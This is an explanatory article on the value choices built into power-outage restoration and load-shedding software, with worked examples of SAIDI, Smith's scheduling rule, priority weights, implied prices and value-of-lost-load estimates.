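# Value choices in automated infrastructure restoration and triage algorithms

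## How is service restored after an outage, and what does software decide?

Power restoration means returning electricity to customers after an outage. A storm can damage a network in hundreds of places at once, and a shortage can leave too little power to meet demand. In either case the utility cannot serve everyone at once, so it needs a restoration order, which is the sequence in which crews repair damaged parts or operators reconnect customers. Dispatchers have long worked out this order from maps, phone calls and experience, and software now does part of that work. A controller is a program that chooses or recommends these repairs or reconnections, with or without human approval.

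The order of restoration matters because the same wait does far more harm to a person whose breathing machine runs on mains power than to an empty warehouse. Water, gas and telephone networks raise the same problem, but electricity is the main case here because it has the most evidence.

### From the power station to the home

High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity over long distances from power stations to substations, where transformers lower the voltage. Several lines called feeders, or circuits, leave each substation. Each feeder serves hundreds or thousands of customers, and operators usually switch it on or off as one unit. Smaller tap lines branch off the feeder into side streets, and a service line runs from the tap line to each building. *Restoration Priorities*, a customer guide from MidAmerican Energy, a utility in the American Midwest, says that its substations usually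 serve several thousand people each, its feeders several hundred to more than 1,000 customers, and its tap lines 20 to a few hundred homes and businesses.

Most local power networks branch like a tree, so power reaches a home by one route at a time. Repairing a tap line restores no one's power while the feeder above it is dead, so upstream repairs must often come first. But different crews can work on different levels at once, and when two feeders are down, the network's layout doesn't determine which to repair first.

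### Scarce crews, scarce supply, scarce starting power

After a storm, a utility usually has enough electricity but is short of repair crews and information. According to *Repair Crew Routing for Infrastructure Network Restoration under Incomplete Information* (2025), a dispatcher often knows which customers have lost power but not where the damage is, because someone has to go and look for it. Storm repair can last days, and it leaves the most room for choice because many jobs are possible at any moment and few depend on each other.

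Load shedding means deliberately cutting off customers because supply cannot meet demand. The utility has little time to act, and an outside body sets how much it must cut. On 25 May 2025 the transmission lines into New Orleans could not carry enough power, although there was plenty elsewhere. At 4:21 the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the high-voltage grid across much of the central United States, ordered the utility Entergy to shed 500 megawatts. Nine minutes later it ordered a neighbouring utility, Cleco, to shed 100 megawatts. Such an emergency requires corrective action within 30 minutes. About 100,000 customers lost power, according to Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025). Entergy (2025) says in its after-action report that its own services company carried out the order.

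MISO set the number of megawatts and the area, and the utility chose which customers to cut off. Entergy's *Understanding load shed* describes how operators switch customers off in groups sized to the megawatts required, usually rotate the outage among groups, and try to avoid critical customers. Each group's turn generally lasts from about 15 minutes to an hour, according to PJM, the grid operator for a large part of the eastern United States, though some cuts stay fixed on one area until service returns. ERCOT's *Trending Topic Load Shed* (2024) explains that the Texas grid operator does not even know where the hospitals and water plants on the protected lists are, because local utilities keep those lists.

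Operators have the least discretion after a total blackout, at least at the start. Most large power stations need outside electricity before they can run, so operators begin with the few plants that can start alone, called blackstart units, or with a live connection to a neighbouring grid. They then reconnect customers in blocks sized to keep frequency and voltage within limits. If a block is the wrong size, the restored section can collapse again.

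The power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal failed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, energised its first substation, at Hernani, through the link with France ten minutes after the failure. ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) reports that hydroelectric plants and a link with Morocco also helped restore power. After some failed first attempts, eight separate restarted "islands" were running in Spain by 15:30, according to a summary of the official findings in Power Peak Digest. Every Spanish transmission substation was live by 4:00 the next morning, and by 7:00 Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95% of demand.

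Around 17:00 the company announced that power was back in parts of ten regions, including Catalonia, Galicia and Andalusia. About an hour later it added areas of Madrid. The first announcement did not include the capital, which is consistent with a restoration order that depended more on where starting power was available than on how many people were waiting, though the announcements alone cannot prove it.

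The North American rules for such a restart make an unusually clear distinction between physical constraints and choices. NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, a mandatory standard approved by FERC (2018), the US federal energy regulator, requires each transmission operator to have a restoration plan. The plan must carry the system to the point where the need to control frequency or voltage no longer determines which load comes next. After that, the operator needs some other reason for choosing the next load.

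### The sequence utilities publish

Most utilities describe their storm procedure to customers in similar terms. In the US Department of Energy's *Restoring Power After a Storm* (2018), the first step is to make sure that no power flows through downed lines. Crews then restore power plants, transmission lines and substations, followed by essential services such as hospitals, nursing homes and water systems. Next come the repairs that restore power to the most customers in the least time, and finally individual homes. For each step, the table separates what the network determines from what someone still has to decide.

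| Step | What physics and safety fix | What remains a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Downed lines must be dead before anyone works near them | Which streets to clear first |
| Plants, transmission, substations | Customers downstream have no supply without them | Which line or substation to repair first when several are down |
| Critical facilities | Each site needs a live path from upstream | Which sites qualify, and how far ahead of others they go |
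| Large groups of customers | A feeder must be live before its tap lines | Ranking jobs by customer count and speed, instead of need or time already waited |
| Single homes | The street's line must be live first | Leaving all of them to the end |

The last row involves a choice that is easy to overlook. Once a street has power, a crew could repair one house's service line right away. Sending the crew to a bigger job instead is reasonable, but the wiring doesn't require it.

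The same physics governs every utility's network, so differences between utilities' restoration sequences are further evidence that parts of the sequence are choices. FirstEnergy's *Service Restoration Process* places hospitals, police, fire and emergency-call centres ahead of main feeders, but warns that conditions may change the order. National Grid's *Our Restoration Process* has crews restore such sites while they repair transmission lines and substations. In New York State, NYSEG's *How We Restore Power* also names customers on life-support equipment, whom the federal summary omits. Hawaiian Electric's *Storm Center* includes military facilities and airports in the first group. In Connecticut, UI's *How We Restore* leaves the ranking of hospitals and evacuation centres to municipal officials.

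### What the software decides

Three kinds of program do most of the work, and they differ in how much they settle without a person.

An outage management system records which customers have lost power. It receives trouble tickets from phone calls, automatic meters and sensors on the lines. The software traces reports from several homes up the network to the device they have in common, and proposes that device as the likely location of the fault. Dispatchers work from that estimate. Central Hudson, another New York utility, tells customers in *Minimizing Outages* that more calls make the estimate more accurate. So a street where few people call and meters do not report automatically may show up late or in the wrong place, which can affect the order of restoration even if no one intends it.

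Software can also switch circuits automatically. Engineers call this fault location, isolation and service restoration, or FLISR. Suppose a feeder has three sections and a tree falls on the middle one. The breaker at the substation opens and stays open. Following the steps in Oracle's *Fault Location, Isolation and Service Restoration (FLISR)*, the software confirms that the breaker has locked out, uses fault indicators along the line to find the damaged section, and runs a power-flow calculation based on the load before the fault. It then plans to open the switches on both sides of the damage. The first section gets power from the substation again, and the third can get it from a neighbouring feeder if that feeder has spare capacity.

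Whether a person approves the plan depends on the system and how it is configured. Oracle offers a closed-loop mode and a manual mode in which an operator must step in before any device moves. Alabama Power's system checks its own plans for problems and carries out the switching steps, according to T&D World's *Alabama Power's Distribution System Advancements*. Other schemes put the logic in the field devices. *Integrating a Fault Location Isolation and Restoration System*, from the manufacturers' association NEMA, presents it as an advantage that these schemes don't have to wait for instructions from the control room. They restore the undamaged parts of a line in seconds.

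Restoring service usually involves no hard choice, since both healthy sections can be reconnected. A choice is needed when the neighbouring feeder can carry only some of the extra load. The usual aim is then to reconnect as many customers as possible. This aim is an objective function, the formula whose value an algorithm tries to maximise or minimise. In a plain count, a hospital is one customer unless somebody has given it a higher priority weight.

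The third kind of program sends out crews. *Operator-in-the-Loop Rolling Dispatch for Damage-Assessment Crews Under Partial Storm Information* (Shah, Tajmajer and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Eversource, a New England utility, for the crews who inspect damage before repairs begin. Each ticket gets a priority score. A flag for a priority customer or critical location counts first, then the number of customers affected, then the age of the ticket. The program subtracts the travel distance from the score and matches crews to tickets to maximize the total. It repeats this to give each crew a list of three jobs. A human operator may accept, change, reject or lock any assignment, and the first job becomes an instruction only after this step.

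The engineers replayed a storm of 7 March 2025, with 27 crews and 272 tickets. The crews' actual assignments required 1,930 miles of driving, and the program's required 1,229. Part of that saving arises because the real record includes delays and detours that the simulation leaves out, so a comparison between simulated policies is more informative. A policy that put customer numbers first drove 1,280 miles, and each crew's first three tickets covered 759 customers in total, against 631 for the proposed method. Driving 51 more miles would therefore have brought inspectors early to damage affecting 128 more customers. Shah and colleagues don't claim that either answer is right. One coefficient sets how heavily distance counts against priority, and they advise reviewing it when a storm begins and then holding it fixed. The operator who approves each job therefore works from a ranking in which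 the trade-off between distance and priority has already been set.

Newer research programs separate checking which actions are allowed from choosing which to take. The dispatcher in *Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm Distribution System Restoration* (2026) first blocks actions that would break power-flow limits or switching rules, and a learned policy then chooses among the rest.

### The measure behind "most customers first"

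Utilities and regulators commonly judge reliability by the System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI). The Rural Utilities Service, the US agency that lends to rural utilities, defines it in its guidance *Interruption Reporting and Service Continuity Objectives for Electric Distribution Systems* (2009) as the sum of all customers' interruption times divided by the number of customers served. Only interruptions longer than five minutes count.

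A hypothetical utility has 10,000 customers and one available crew. A broken feeder has cut off 1,000 customers, and a broken tap line elsewhere has cut off 50. Each repair takes two hours.

- Feeder first: (1,000 × 120 + 50 × 240) ÷ 10,000 = 13.2 minutes
- Tap line first: (50 × 120 + 1,000 × 240) ÷ 10,000 = 24.6 minutes

Repairing the feeder first nearly halves SAIDI. More generally, if travel time is ignored, a single crew minimises SAIDI by ranking jobs by customers reconnected per minute of repair, highest first. The tap line would go first only if the crew could fix it in under six minutes. The ranking does not depend on who the 50 customers are or how long they waited last time. *Energy Equity in Power System Operations and Planning*, a briefing by the Energy Systems Integration Group, warns that SAIDI can therefore leave the same customers with the longest outages every time. Under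 the Rural Utilities Service guidance, an interruption begins when the utility learns of it, so the hours a neighbourhood spends without power before then do not count towards SAIDI.

In some places, a company's earnings depend partly on the index. The Australian Energy Regulator's *SA Power Networks distribution determination 2020–25* (2020) set an incentive rate for SAIDI of 0.0461 on urban feeders and 0.0086 on rural ones. Cutting a minute from the urban average therefore earns the company more than cutting a minute from the rural one. This doesn't mean an urban household counts five times as much as a rural one, because a minute on the urban average covers many more people.

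This incentive is weaker in large storms. Utilities usually exclude "major event days", when the daily figure passes a statistical threshold, from the SAIDI they use to track routine reliability. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, explain that a single extreme storm would otherwise dominate the yearly figure. Major events caused 80% of the 11 hours of service that American customers lost on average in 2024, according to EIA's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025), so the routine index omits most of that year's outage time. Since utilities publish the most-customers-first rule for storms as well, the index cannot be the only reason they follow it. Speed, public pressure and the appeal of helping more people sooner are likely reasons too. The storm index that Ahmad and Dobson propose adds up the logarithms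 of the customer minutes lost in each large event, which makes the figure more stable but still treats every customer's minute alike.

Some regulators look at the worst-performing circuits as well as the system average. According to a technical paper by the equipment maker S&C Electric, no feeder in Texas with ten or more customers should have a SAIDI more than 300% above the system average for two years running, and Alberta requires utilities to report on the worst 3% of circuits. Concentric Energy Advisors' *Customer-Focused Reliability Metrics* (2026) recommends counting the customers who suffer repeated or very long interruptions. These measures show where service is persistently bad, but not which of two dead feeders should get the next crew.

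Once the wires are safe and the upstream network is live, the remaining choices about restoration may be made by a control-room operator, a city official who ranked the shelters, or an engineer who set a coefficient before the storm. They may also depend on a customer count that nobody has reviewed for years.

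## How does an ordering rule rank people and places?

Counting customers is one way to rank repairs, and it is a special case of a more general formula. Each place that has lost power gets a priority weight. The program then looks for the order of repairs that makes this total as small as possible:

total harm = the sum, over all places, of priority weight × hours without service

Tan, Qiu and colleagues (2017) apply this formula to storm repairs in *Scheduling Post-Disaster Repairs in Electricity Distribution Networks* and call the total "harm". If every customer has a weight of 1, the total is customer-hours lost, so minimising it also minimises SAIDI. If the weights are megawatts, the total is undelivered energy, and if they are dollars lost per hour, it is economic loss. The calculation is the same in all three cases, but changing the weights can reverse the order in which people get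 their power back.

### Smith's rule

Suppose one crew has several repairs to make, and that travel time is negligible and no repair depends on another. Job 1 takes p₁ hours and restores places with a total weight of w₁. Job 2 takes p₂ hours and restores places with a total weight of w₂. The current plan puts job 1 immediately before job 2.

Swapping the two jobs makes no difference to anyone else, because together they take the same time in either order. The customers waiting for job 2 get power p₁ hours sooner, which lowers the total harm by w₂ × p₁. The customers waiting for job 1 get it p₂ hours later, which raises the harm by w₁ × p₂. The swap is therefore worth making if w₂ × p₁ is larger than w₁ × p₂. Dividing both sides by p₁ × p₂ gives the condition in a more useful form:

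w₂ ÷ p₂ > w₁ ÷ p₁

If a job with a lower ratio of weight to repair time comes directly before one with a higher ratio, a planner can improve the list by swapping them. When no such pair remains, the list runs from the highest ratio to the lowest, and no other order does better. W. E. Smith published this rule in 1956, and *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020) includes a proof that uses the same swap.

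The usual published rule is to restore the most customers in the least time, which is roughly Smith's rule with customers as weights. Tan and colleagues quote it from the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned American utilities, and contrast it with FirstEnergy's description, which puts the outages with the most customers first, however long they take to fix. Suppose one repair takes ten hours and restores 1,000 customers, and another takes one hour and restores 900. Doing the ten-hour repair first results in 19,900 customer-hours of outage, compared with 11,900 if the one-hour repair goes first.

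### Four orders for the same damage

In an invented example, a storm has broken three lines and one crew is available.

| Job | Repair time | Customers | Load | Economic loss per hour | Device users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 hours | 2,400 homes | 3 MW | $6,000 | 6 |
| B | 3 hours | 60 businesses | 1.5 MW | $90,000 | 0 |
| C | 2 hours | 300 homes | 0.4 MW | $600 | 12 |

Smith's rule divides each figure by the repair time and sorts the results.

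| What the weight counts | A | B | C | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 600 | 20 | 150 | A-C-B |
| Load (MW) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.2 | A-B-C |
| Economic loss | $1,500 | $30,000 | $300 | B-A-C |
| Device users | 1.5 | 0 | 6 | C-A-B |

Each order is the best possible for its own measure. The 12 device users on line C wait nine hours if the program counts load or money, six if it counts customers, and two if it counts device users. The businesses on line B wait from three to nine hours. The disagreement between these orders is about what to count, so better estimates of repair times or a faster computer would not settle which one to use.

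### The implied price

A planner who cares about both money and device users needs an exchange rate between them. Let v be the number of dollars that the planner would accept in extra losses to spare one device user one hour without power. Adding v for each device user to the hourly losses gives these ratios:

- A: (6,000 + 6v) ÷ 4 = 1,500 + 1.5v
- B: 90,000 ÷ 3 = 30,000
- C: (600 + 12v) ÷ 2 = 300 + 6v

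Job C overtakes job A when v reaches about $267. It overtakes B at $4,950, and A overtakes B at $19,000.

| Value of v | Best order | Economic loss | Device-user hours without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $267 | B-A-C | $317,400 | 150 |
| $267 to $4,950 | B-C-A | $327,000 | 114 |
| $4,950 to $19,000 | C-B-A | $505,200 | 78 |
| Above $19,000 | C-A-B | $847,200 | 60 |

The last two columns show where the thresholds come from. Switching from B-A-C to B-C-A costs an extra $9,600 and saves 36 device-user hours, or $267 per hour saved. Moving C ahead of B as well saves another 36 hours but costs another $178,200, or $4,950 per hour saved.

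A controller that chooses B-C-A therefore behaves as if v lay between $267 and $4,950. This is its implied price, the exchange rate between two kinds of harm that its chosen order reveals, even if nobody entered a value for v into the program. Further decisions can narrow the range. If the same controller later turned down a chance to save device-user hours at $1,000 each, the range would shrink to between $267 and $1,000.

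An implied price depends on which harms the calculation includes. The customer-count order, A-C-B, loses $837,600 and leaves device users without power for 96 hours in total. C-B-A is better on both measures, so no value of v could lead to A-C-B. Someone might still have had a good reason to choose A-C-B, because it loses only 11,940 customer-hours, against 22,500 for C-B-A. Choosing it therefore doesn't show that the person was irrational or indifferent to device users. A wrong estimate of a repair time could also produce an order that nobody intended. The implied price describes the effect of a decision and is weaker evidence of the decision-maker's intent.

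### What the formula counts

Even the choice of unit can change how much a rule favors critical loads over ordinary ones. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) describes a system that scores possible actions before language models combine the best ones into plans. The score is 0.40 times the priority-weighted load that an action would restore, plus 0.25 times the further load it would bring within reach, plus 0.35 if the action restores a critical load. The similar weights of 0.35 and 0.40 don't mean that critical and ordinary loads count almost equally, because the first two terms are in units of load and the last is a yes-or-no flag.

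Suppose a critical load of 0.4 MW and an ordinary load of 1 MW both have a priority weight of 1, and restoring either one makes nothing else reachable. If the program measures load in megawatts, the critical load scores 0.51 and the ordinary one 0.40, so the critical load ranks higher. If it measures load in kilowatts, the scores are 160.35 and 400, and the ordinary load ranks higher. The critical flag adds as much to the score as 0.875 units of load, whichever unit the programmer chose. Chowdhury and Li intend the score only to rank actions for a shortlist, and later steps compare whole plans, but those plans can't include an action that missed the shortlist.

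Some formulas also include penalties. Like Eversource's dispatch program, the objective function in *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (2026) subtracts travel distance, in this case from restored load, which counts against places far from a depot. *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (2026) penalizes dropping already restored load. Setting the size of that penalty requires judging whether a second interruption is worse than a longer first one. People could reasonably disagree, and the answer may differ between a household and a factory.

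### Where the weights come from

Research on restoration usually takes the weights as given. Tan and colleagues suggest that a major hospital should have a higher weight than a similar amount of residential load, but they leave the numbers to utilities, calling this "outside the scope of this paper". In their tests, each point on the network gets a random weight between 0 and 1, except for one randomly chosen point, which gets a weight of 5. This is a sensible way to test an algorithm's speed, but the results can't show whether any real group of people would be better off.

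The restart planner in *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (Zou, Nikzad and colleagues, 2026) uses dimensionless weights that can be set to "reflect operator preferences". Its formula counts whether each block of load is on or off, so with equal weights the smallest block, at 3 MW, would count as much as the largest, at 16 MW. Zou and colleagues suggest that the weights could depend on the size of the load and whether it is critical infrastructure.

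A weight can be hard to judge because facilities depend on each other. *Resilience Enhancement of Electricity-Computing Interdependency System against Contingency* (2026) examines how to share scarce power among facilities that include a data centre. With a low weight of 0.25, the data centre ranks lower, and at 60% of normal supply the power is spread across facilities at all three priority levels. But some of those facilities need computing as well as electricity to work, so whoever sets the data centre's weight is partly setting theirs too.

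Rostamzadeh, Kapourchali and colleagues (2023), in *Outage Management of Power Distribution Systems with Electricity-Dependent Medically-Vulnerable Critical Loads*, build the weights from stated criteria instead. They rank load points, the places on the network where device users live, by four criteria: distance from a shelter or healthcare facility, type of medical device, socio-economic status and average age. Industry experts and community informants compare the criteria two at a time, on a scale from "equally important" to "exceedingly more important". The researchers represent each answer as a range of numbers, to allow for imprecise judgement, and average the answers into weights.

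In the worked case, distance is moderately more important than device type, strongly more important than socio-economic status and exceedingly more important than age. The resulting weights are 0.57 for distance, 0.28 for device type, 0.13 for socio-economic status and 0.04 for age. The same procedure then scores five load points on each criterion. Load point 42 ranks first with a final weight of 0.37, and load point 38 is second with 0.19. Distance puts load point 42 ahead, even though it scores only 0.09 on device type and load point 38 scores 0.40.

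There is a case for this, since a person who can reach a shelter with a generator has an alternative that someone far away on a flooded road may not have. But a ventilator user close to a shelter may be unable to travel at all. If distance and device type exchanged weights, load point 34 would rank first and load point 42 would drop to third, based on the published scores. Rostamzadeh and colleagues publish both the comparisons and the scores, so a reader can check this with a calculator, which isn't possible when a weight is only a number in a file.

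The final formula multiplies each load point's weight by the kilowatts it goes without. A point with twice the demand therefore counts twice as much, even if the same number of device users live there.

### Constraints and strict priority

A program can also protect a place with a constraint, a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. Under strict priority, for instance, the program first minimises the hours that device users spend without power, and uses money only to choose among plans that are equally good for them.

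In the three-job example, strict priority gives C-A-B, the same order as any v above $19,000. But if line B supplied a plant that loses $9 million an hour instead of $90,000, a controller with v set at $20,000 would choose B-C-A. Strict priority would still give C-A-B, at an extra cost of about $54 million to save 54 device-user hours, or roughly $1 million per hour saved. The order would stay the same even if the plant's losses were a thousand times larger, because strict priority sets no limit on the cost of saving a device-user hour.

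Some people would defend that result. They may think that avoiding a commercial loss never justifies prolonging an outage that could kill someone, and a strict rule is easier to check than a weight. But strict priority treats a small inconvenience to a protected person the same as a danger to that person's life. Many device users have a battery that lasts a few hours, and under the rule, sparing them even the first of those hours would come before avoiding any commercial loss, however large. A narrower rule could apply strict priority only once a battery is likely to be empty, but the utility would need to know about the batteries.

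A deadline also implies a price. If the planner minimises economic loss but must restore power to line C within five hours, the best order is B-C-A. With a four-hour limit, C must come first, and the cheapest order is C-B-A. Tightening the deadline by one hour adds $178,200 to the losses, which is again $4,950 per device-user hour, even though the rule contains no dollar figure.

The model of medically vulnerable load points shows how a guarantee affects everyone else. It has two connected test feeders. One has lost its substation, so its five load points depend on spare capacity from the other. Power reaches each load point on up to three conductors, called phases. Without any guarantee, load point 34 gets no power, while load point 36, which has less than half the weight of load point 34, gets about 20% of its load on one phase, because wiring and voltage limits prevent the program from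 allocating power by weight alone.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues then require at least 20% service on one phase at load point 34. Two other points lose a little service, and the weighted shortfall rises by 0.3%. In another run, they require at least 10% service on two phases at every load point. The shortfall rises by 1.8%, and load point 42, which has the highest weight, drops from full service to about 40% on one of its phases. Every point now has a phase that is at least partly live, and the utility might be able to switch medical equipment onto it. Whether that is worth the loss at load point 42 depends on whether 10% of the load is enough to run the equipment.

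The same model also contains a stricter priority that is not represented by any weight in the formula. The healthy feeder serves all its own customers first and passes on only what is left, so its ordinary customers rank ahead of the device users on the other feeder.

Very large weights work almost like strict priority. Zou and colleagues give generators far higher weights than loads, and loads far higher weights than power lines. Favoring generators has a practical justification, since each one that restarts makes it possible to serve more customers sooner. For frequency they use a true constraint, which is that it may not fall by more than 1 Hz after any action. Without this limit, the plan is the fastest of the three they compare, but in simulation the frequency falls by more than 3 Hz. On a real grid, that would set off automatic protection and could halt the recovery. A hard limit is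 easier to defend here than in the example of the device users, because breaking it could cut off everyone who has already been reconnected.

### How time enters

The basic formula assumes that every hour without power does the same harm as the hour before. If all the device users in the example have batteries that last four hours, and harm begins only when the batteries run out, they face a total of 42 harmful hours under B-C-A and 30 under C-B-A. C-B-A, the more expensive plan, now saves only 12 hours, so the price at which it becomes worthwhile rises from $4,950 to $14,850 an hour. An observer who ignored the batteries would therefore think a controller that chose B-C-A was less generous to device users than it really was.

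A formula can also count later hours less, as investors discount future income. Lenstra and Shmoys include the sorting rule for this case. If each hour of an outage counts half as much as the hour before it, the rule ranks jobs by weight ÷ (2ᵖ − 1), where p is the repair time in hours. With load as the weight, A scores 0.20, B about 0.21 and C about 0.13. The order changes from A-B-C to B-A-C because discounting favours short repairs. *Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling* shows that, under certain conditions, a simple sort still finds the best order for a wider family of changing costs.

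The planning period also affects the order. A program that minimises economic loss over only the next three hours will start with C, the job with the smallest losses, because no other repair would restore any service in that time. Even if B comes next, the total loss is $505,200 instead of $317,400. Programs that plan in short steps usually plan further ahead than the step they commit to. Zou and colleagues' method computes a plan for several steps, carries out the first and then recalculates.

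A repair deadline can protect the people at the back of the queue. The restoration problem in *Distribution Grid Reconfiguration and Restoration via Linearizable Multi-phase Power Flow Modeling* (2026) maximises the total energy served, but requires every damaged line to be repaired before the period ends. This limits how long anyone can wait, but doesn't affect who waits longest.

### Near-ties

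When two jobs have the same ratio, Smith's rule allows either order, and the algorithm in Tan and colleagues chooses arbitrarily. Exact ties may be rare, but on large networks programs also treat nearly equal plans as equal to save computing time. In *Recursive Restoration Refinement*, Rhodes, Coffrin and Roald (2022) let the solver stop once it had a plan within 1% of the best possible. They also tried tolerances of 5% and 10%, which made the plans much worse.

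In the three-job example, B-C-A loses only 3% more money than B-A-C, but the two plans differ by 36 device-user hours. A solver with a 5% tolerance might return either one, depending on which it found first. The program could avoid this with a second criterion, choosing the plan with the fewest device-user hours among those within a few per cent of the lowest possible loss. Someone would still have to set that percentage, which also implies a price for device-user hours.

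### When one repair depends on another

Smith's rule works only when repairs are independent, which they rarely are in power networks. Suppose line C gets its power through a main line, D, which is also broken. D takes one hour to repair and has no customers of its own, so its ratio is zero and Smith's rule would put it last. C would then have no power even after the crew had repaired it.

For a single crew on a branching network, the solution is to rank groups of jobs. Tan and colleagues consider every group that starts with a given damaged line and continues downstream. The line's score is the highest ratio of total weight to total repair time among those groups. D and C together have 12 device users and take three hours, a ratio of 4. That is higher than A's 1.5, so the order for device users is D-C-A-B. For customers, the same group's ratio is 100, between A's 600 and B's 20, so the order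 is A-D-C-B.

The order still depends on v, but the thresholds have changed. The combined ratio for money and device users is now (600 + 12v) ÷ 3, or 200 + 4v. The pair overtakes A once v passes $520 instead of $267, and B once v passes $7,450 instead of $4,950. The device users on line C are in the same danger as before, but reaching them takes an extra hour. Two controllers with the same value of v could therefore treat the same group of people differently because of where a tree fell. An auditor who compared only the waiting times might wrongly conclude that the controllers had different priorities.

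Switches also group people together. *Post-disaster Repair Scheduling in Partially Automated Electricity Distribution Networks* (2019) assigns weights to network sections that regain power as a unit, so a device user waits as long as everyone else on the section. The section's total weight determines its place in the order.

Finding the exact best order soon becomes impractical as crews are added or networks get more complicated. Goemans and Williamson (2000) note that even the one-crew problem is NP-complete for general dependencies, so no known method solves every large case quickly, although some special patterns remain easy. For several crews on a branching network, Tan and colleagues turn the best one-crew list into a schedule by sending each free crew to the next job on the list. They prove that the total harm is never more than 2 − 1/m times the minimum, where m is the number of crews,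 or one and a half times the minimum with two crews. This guarantee applies only to the total, not to any particular street. On a test network with about 2,500 lines, their method had restored roughly 10% more of the network by the halfway point than the Edison Electric Institute and FirstEnergy rules had.

High-voltage networks contain loops, so the usefulness of one line depends on which others are working. Rhodes and colleagues call the task of ordering such repairs the component repair priority problem. The aim is to deliver as much power as possible over the whole repair period. Each repair counts as one step however long it takes, so repair time does not affect the ranking. In the 42 cases that a solver could bring to within 1% of the optimum, the best plans served 93.6% of demand on average. Repairing the largest lines first, which the researchers describe as established industry practice,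 served 77.2%. The better plans began by restoring small networks that connected working generators to customers, because a large line is of little use until it makes that connection.

That is a large improvement, and most customers would probably benefit from it. But the objective function, like a plain customer count, does not account for who receives the power. *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026) gives an example in which it computes the repair plan with the lowest total cost for seven areas over 24 hours. The first two repairs restore supply to the areas with the third- and fourth-highest demand, reconnecting one and linking the other to a neighbour's local generators. Crews then go to an area that already has its own generators and solar panels with storage, because its demand is so high that much of it is still unmet. Areas with low demand and no local source of power, which depend entirely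 on reconnection, may have to wait longer.

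## How is the harm of an outage turned into a number?

A plan that minimises economic loss needs a figure for what an hour without power costs at each place on the network. Planners usually take it from the value of lost load, which estimates what an outage costs customers per unit of undelivered electricity. The Alaska Center for Energy and Power's *Value of Lost Load (VOLL)* defines it as the amount customers would pay to avoid an outage, or would accept as compensation for one. These two amounts can be very different. For example, a family with $200 to spare can't pay more than that to keep an oxygen machine running, but it might refuse any amount of compensation for having the machine switched off.

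Utilities and regulators mostly use the figure to decide how much to spend on preventing outages. Some of its weaknesses matter more when it is used to decide who gets power back first.

### Surveys, output and generators

The usual method is a survey. The best-known American one supplies data for the Interruption Cost Estimate (ICE) Calculator, a free online tool from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The survey describes an outage of a given length to each household, then offers, at a stated price, an imaginary backup service that would prevent it. *ICE Calculator 2.0* (Larsen, Carney and Eto, 2025) gives an example in which a household that accepts a price of $5 is then offered $10, while one that refuses $5 gets no further offer. Other households start at $10 and see the $5 price only if they refuse. A statistical model then estimates the average amount that households would pay.

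Businesses and other organisations estimate their own losses instead. They add up lost production and extra costs, such as overtime and ruined materials, and subtract savings, such as unused fuel. Production that a factory makes up later doesn't count as lost.

Another method divides a region's economic output by the electricity it uses. If a region produces $2 billion of goods and services with 400,000 megawatt-hours (MWh), the method counts each missing MWh as a $5,000 loss. This needs only public statistics, but it assumes that all electricity supports output equally. A five-minute cut can ruin a batch that took all day to make, while a shop may recover some of its lost sales the next morning. London Economics International's *Estimating the Value of Lost Load* (2013) combined this kind of analysis with a literature review for ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. The consultancy advised that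 an accurate figure would require a customer survey.

Researchers can also look at what people spend on backup power. If a shop pays $1,200 a year for a generator and expects to draw 20 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from it during outages, the shop values that electricity at $60 per kWh or more. This method has the advantage of using actual spending, but a family that can't afford a generator will seem to place no value on having power.

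### The latest American figures

*ICE Calculator 2* (Larsen, Carney and Eto, 2026) gives the results from version 2.2 of the tool, in 2025 dollars. "Organisation" here means any customer that is not a household, including shops, factories, schools and healthcare providers.

| Length of outage | Household, per outage | Household, per kWh | Organisation, per outage | Organisation, per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
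| Up to 5 minutes | $1.83 | $20.59 | $548 | $358 |
| 2 hours | $10.91 | $5.03 | $3,571 | $100 |
| 8 hours | $26.62 | $3.07 | $7,708 | $52 |
| 24 hours | $56.66 | $2.18 | $13,878 | $31 |

The household figures have barely changed since version 2.0, which put the cost of a two-hour outage at $10.49 in 2023 dollars. The figure for organisations has risen from $2,839, by about a quarter before inflation, after the researchers surveyed more utilities and revised their model. Costs also vary widely among organisations. About 23% of their answers put the cost of an outage at zero. For a 24-hour outage, the model predicts a loss of $1,460 for an organisation near the bottom of the range of electricity use and $41,525 for one near the top.

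In Texas, ERCOT commissioned its own survey from the consultancy Brattle. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024) gives these values per MWh:

| Customers | 1-hour outage | 4-hour outage | 8-hour outage | 16-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | $3,964 | $2,039 | $1,407 | $1,091 |
| Small businesses | $666,907 | $253,454 | $195,591 | $239,280 |
| Medium and large businesses | $22,721 | $8,064 | $6,507 | $9,463 |
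| All customers | $35,685 | $13,340 | $10,435 | $13,581 |

The four-hour household value is close to the $2,000 per MWh that one restoration experiment uses. The figure for small businesses is so high because they lose a moderate amount in each outage but use very little electricity. A program that ranked feeders by value per MWh, without multiplying by the energy each one needs, would send crews to feeders that serve small shops before almost any others.

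The Texas regulator adopted the estimates for its work on market design, according to Brattle's *Estimating the Value of Electricity Reliability*. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about $25,000 to $53,000 for the overall one-hour value. The average also depends on which customers are included. Texas utilities rarely cut off the large industrial sites that connect directly to the transmission grid, and without those sites the one-hour value rises to $61,394.

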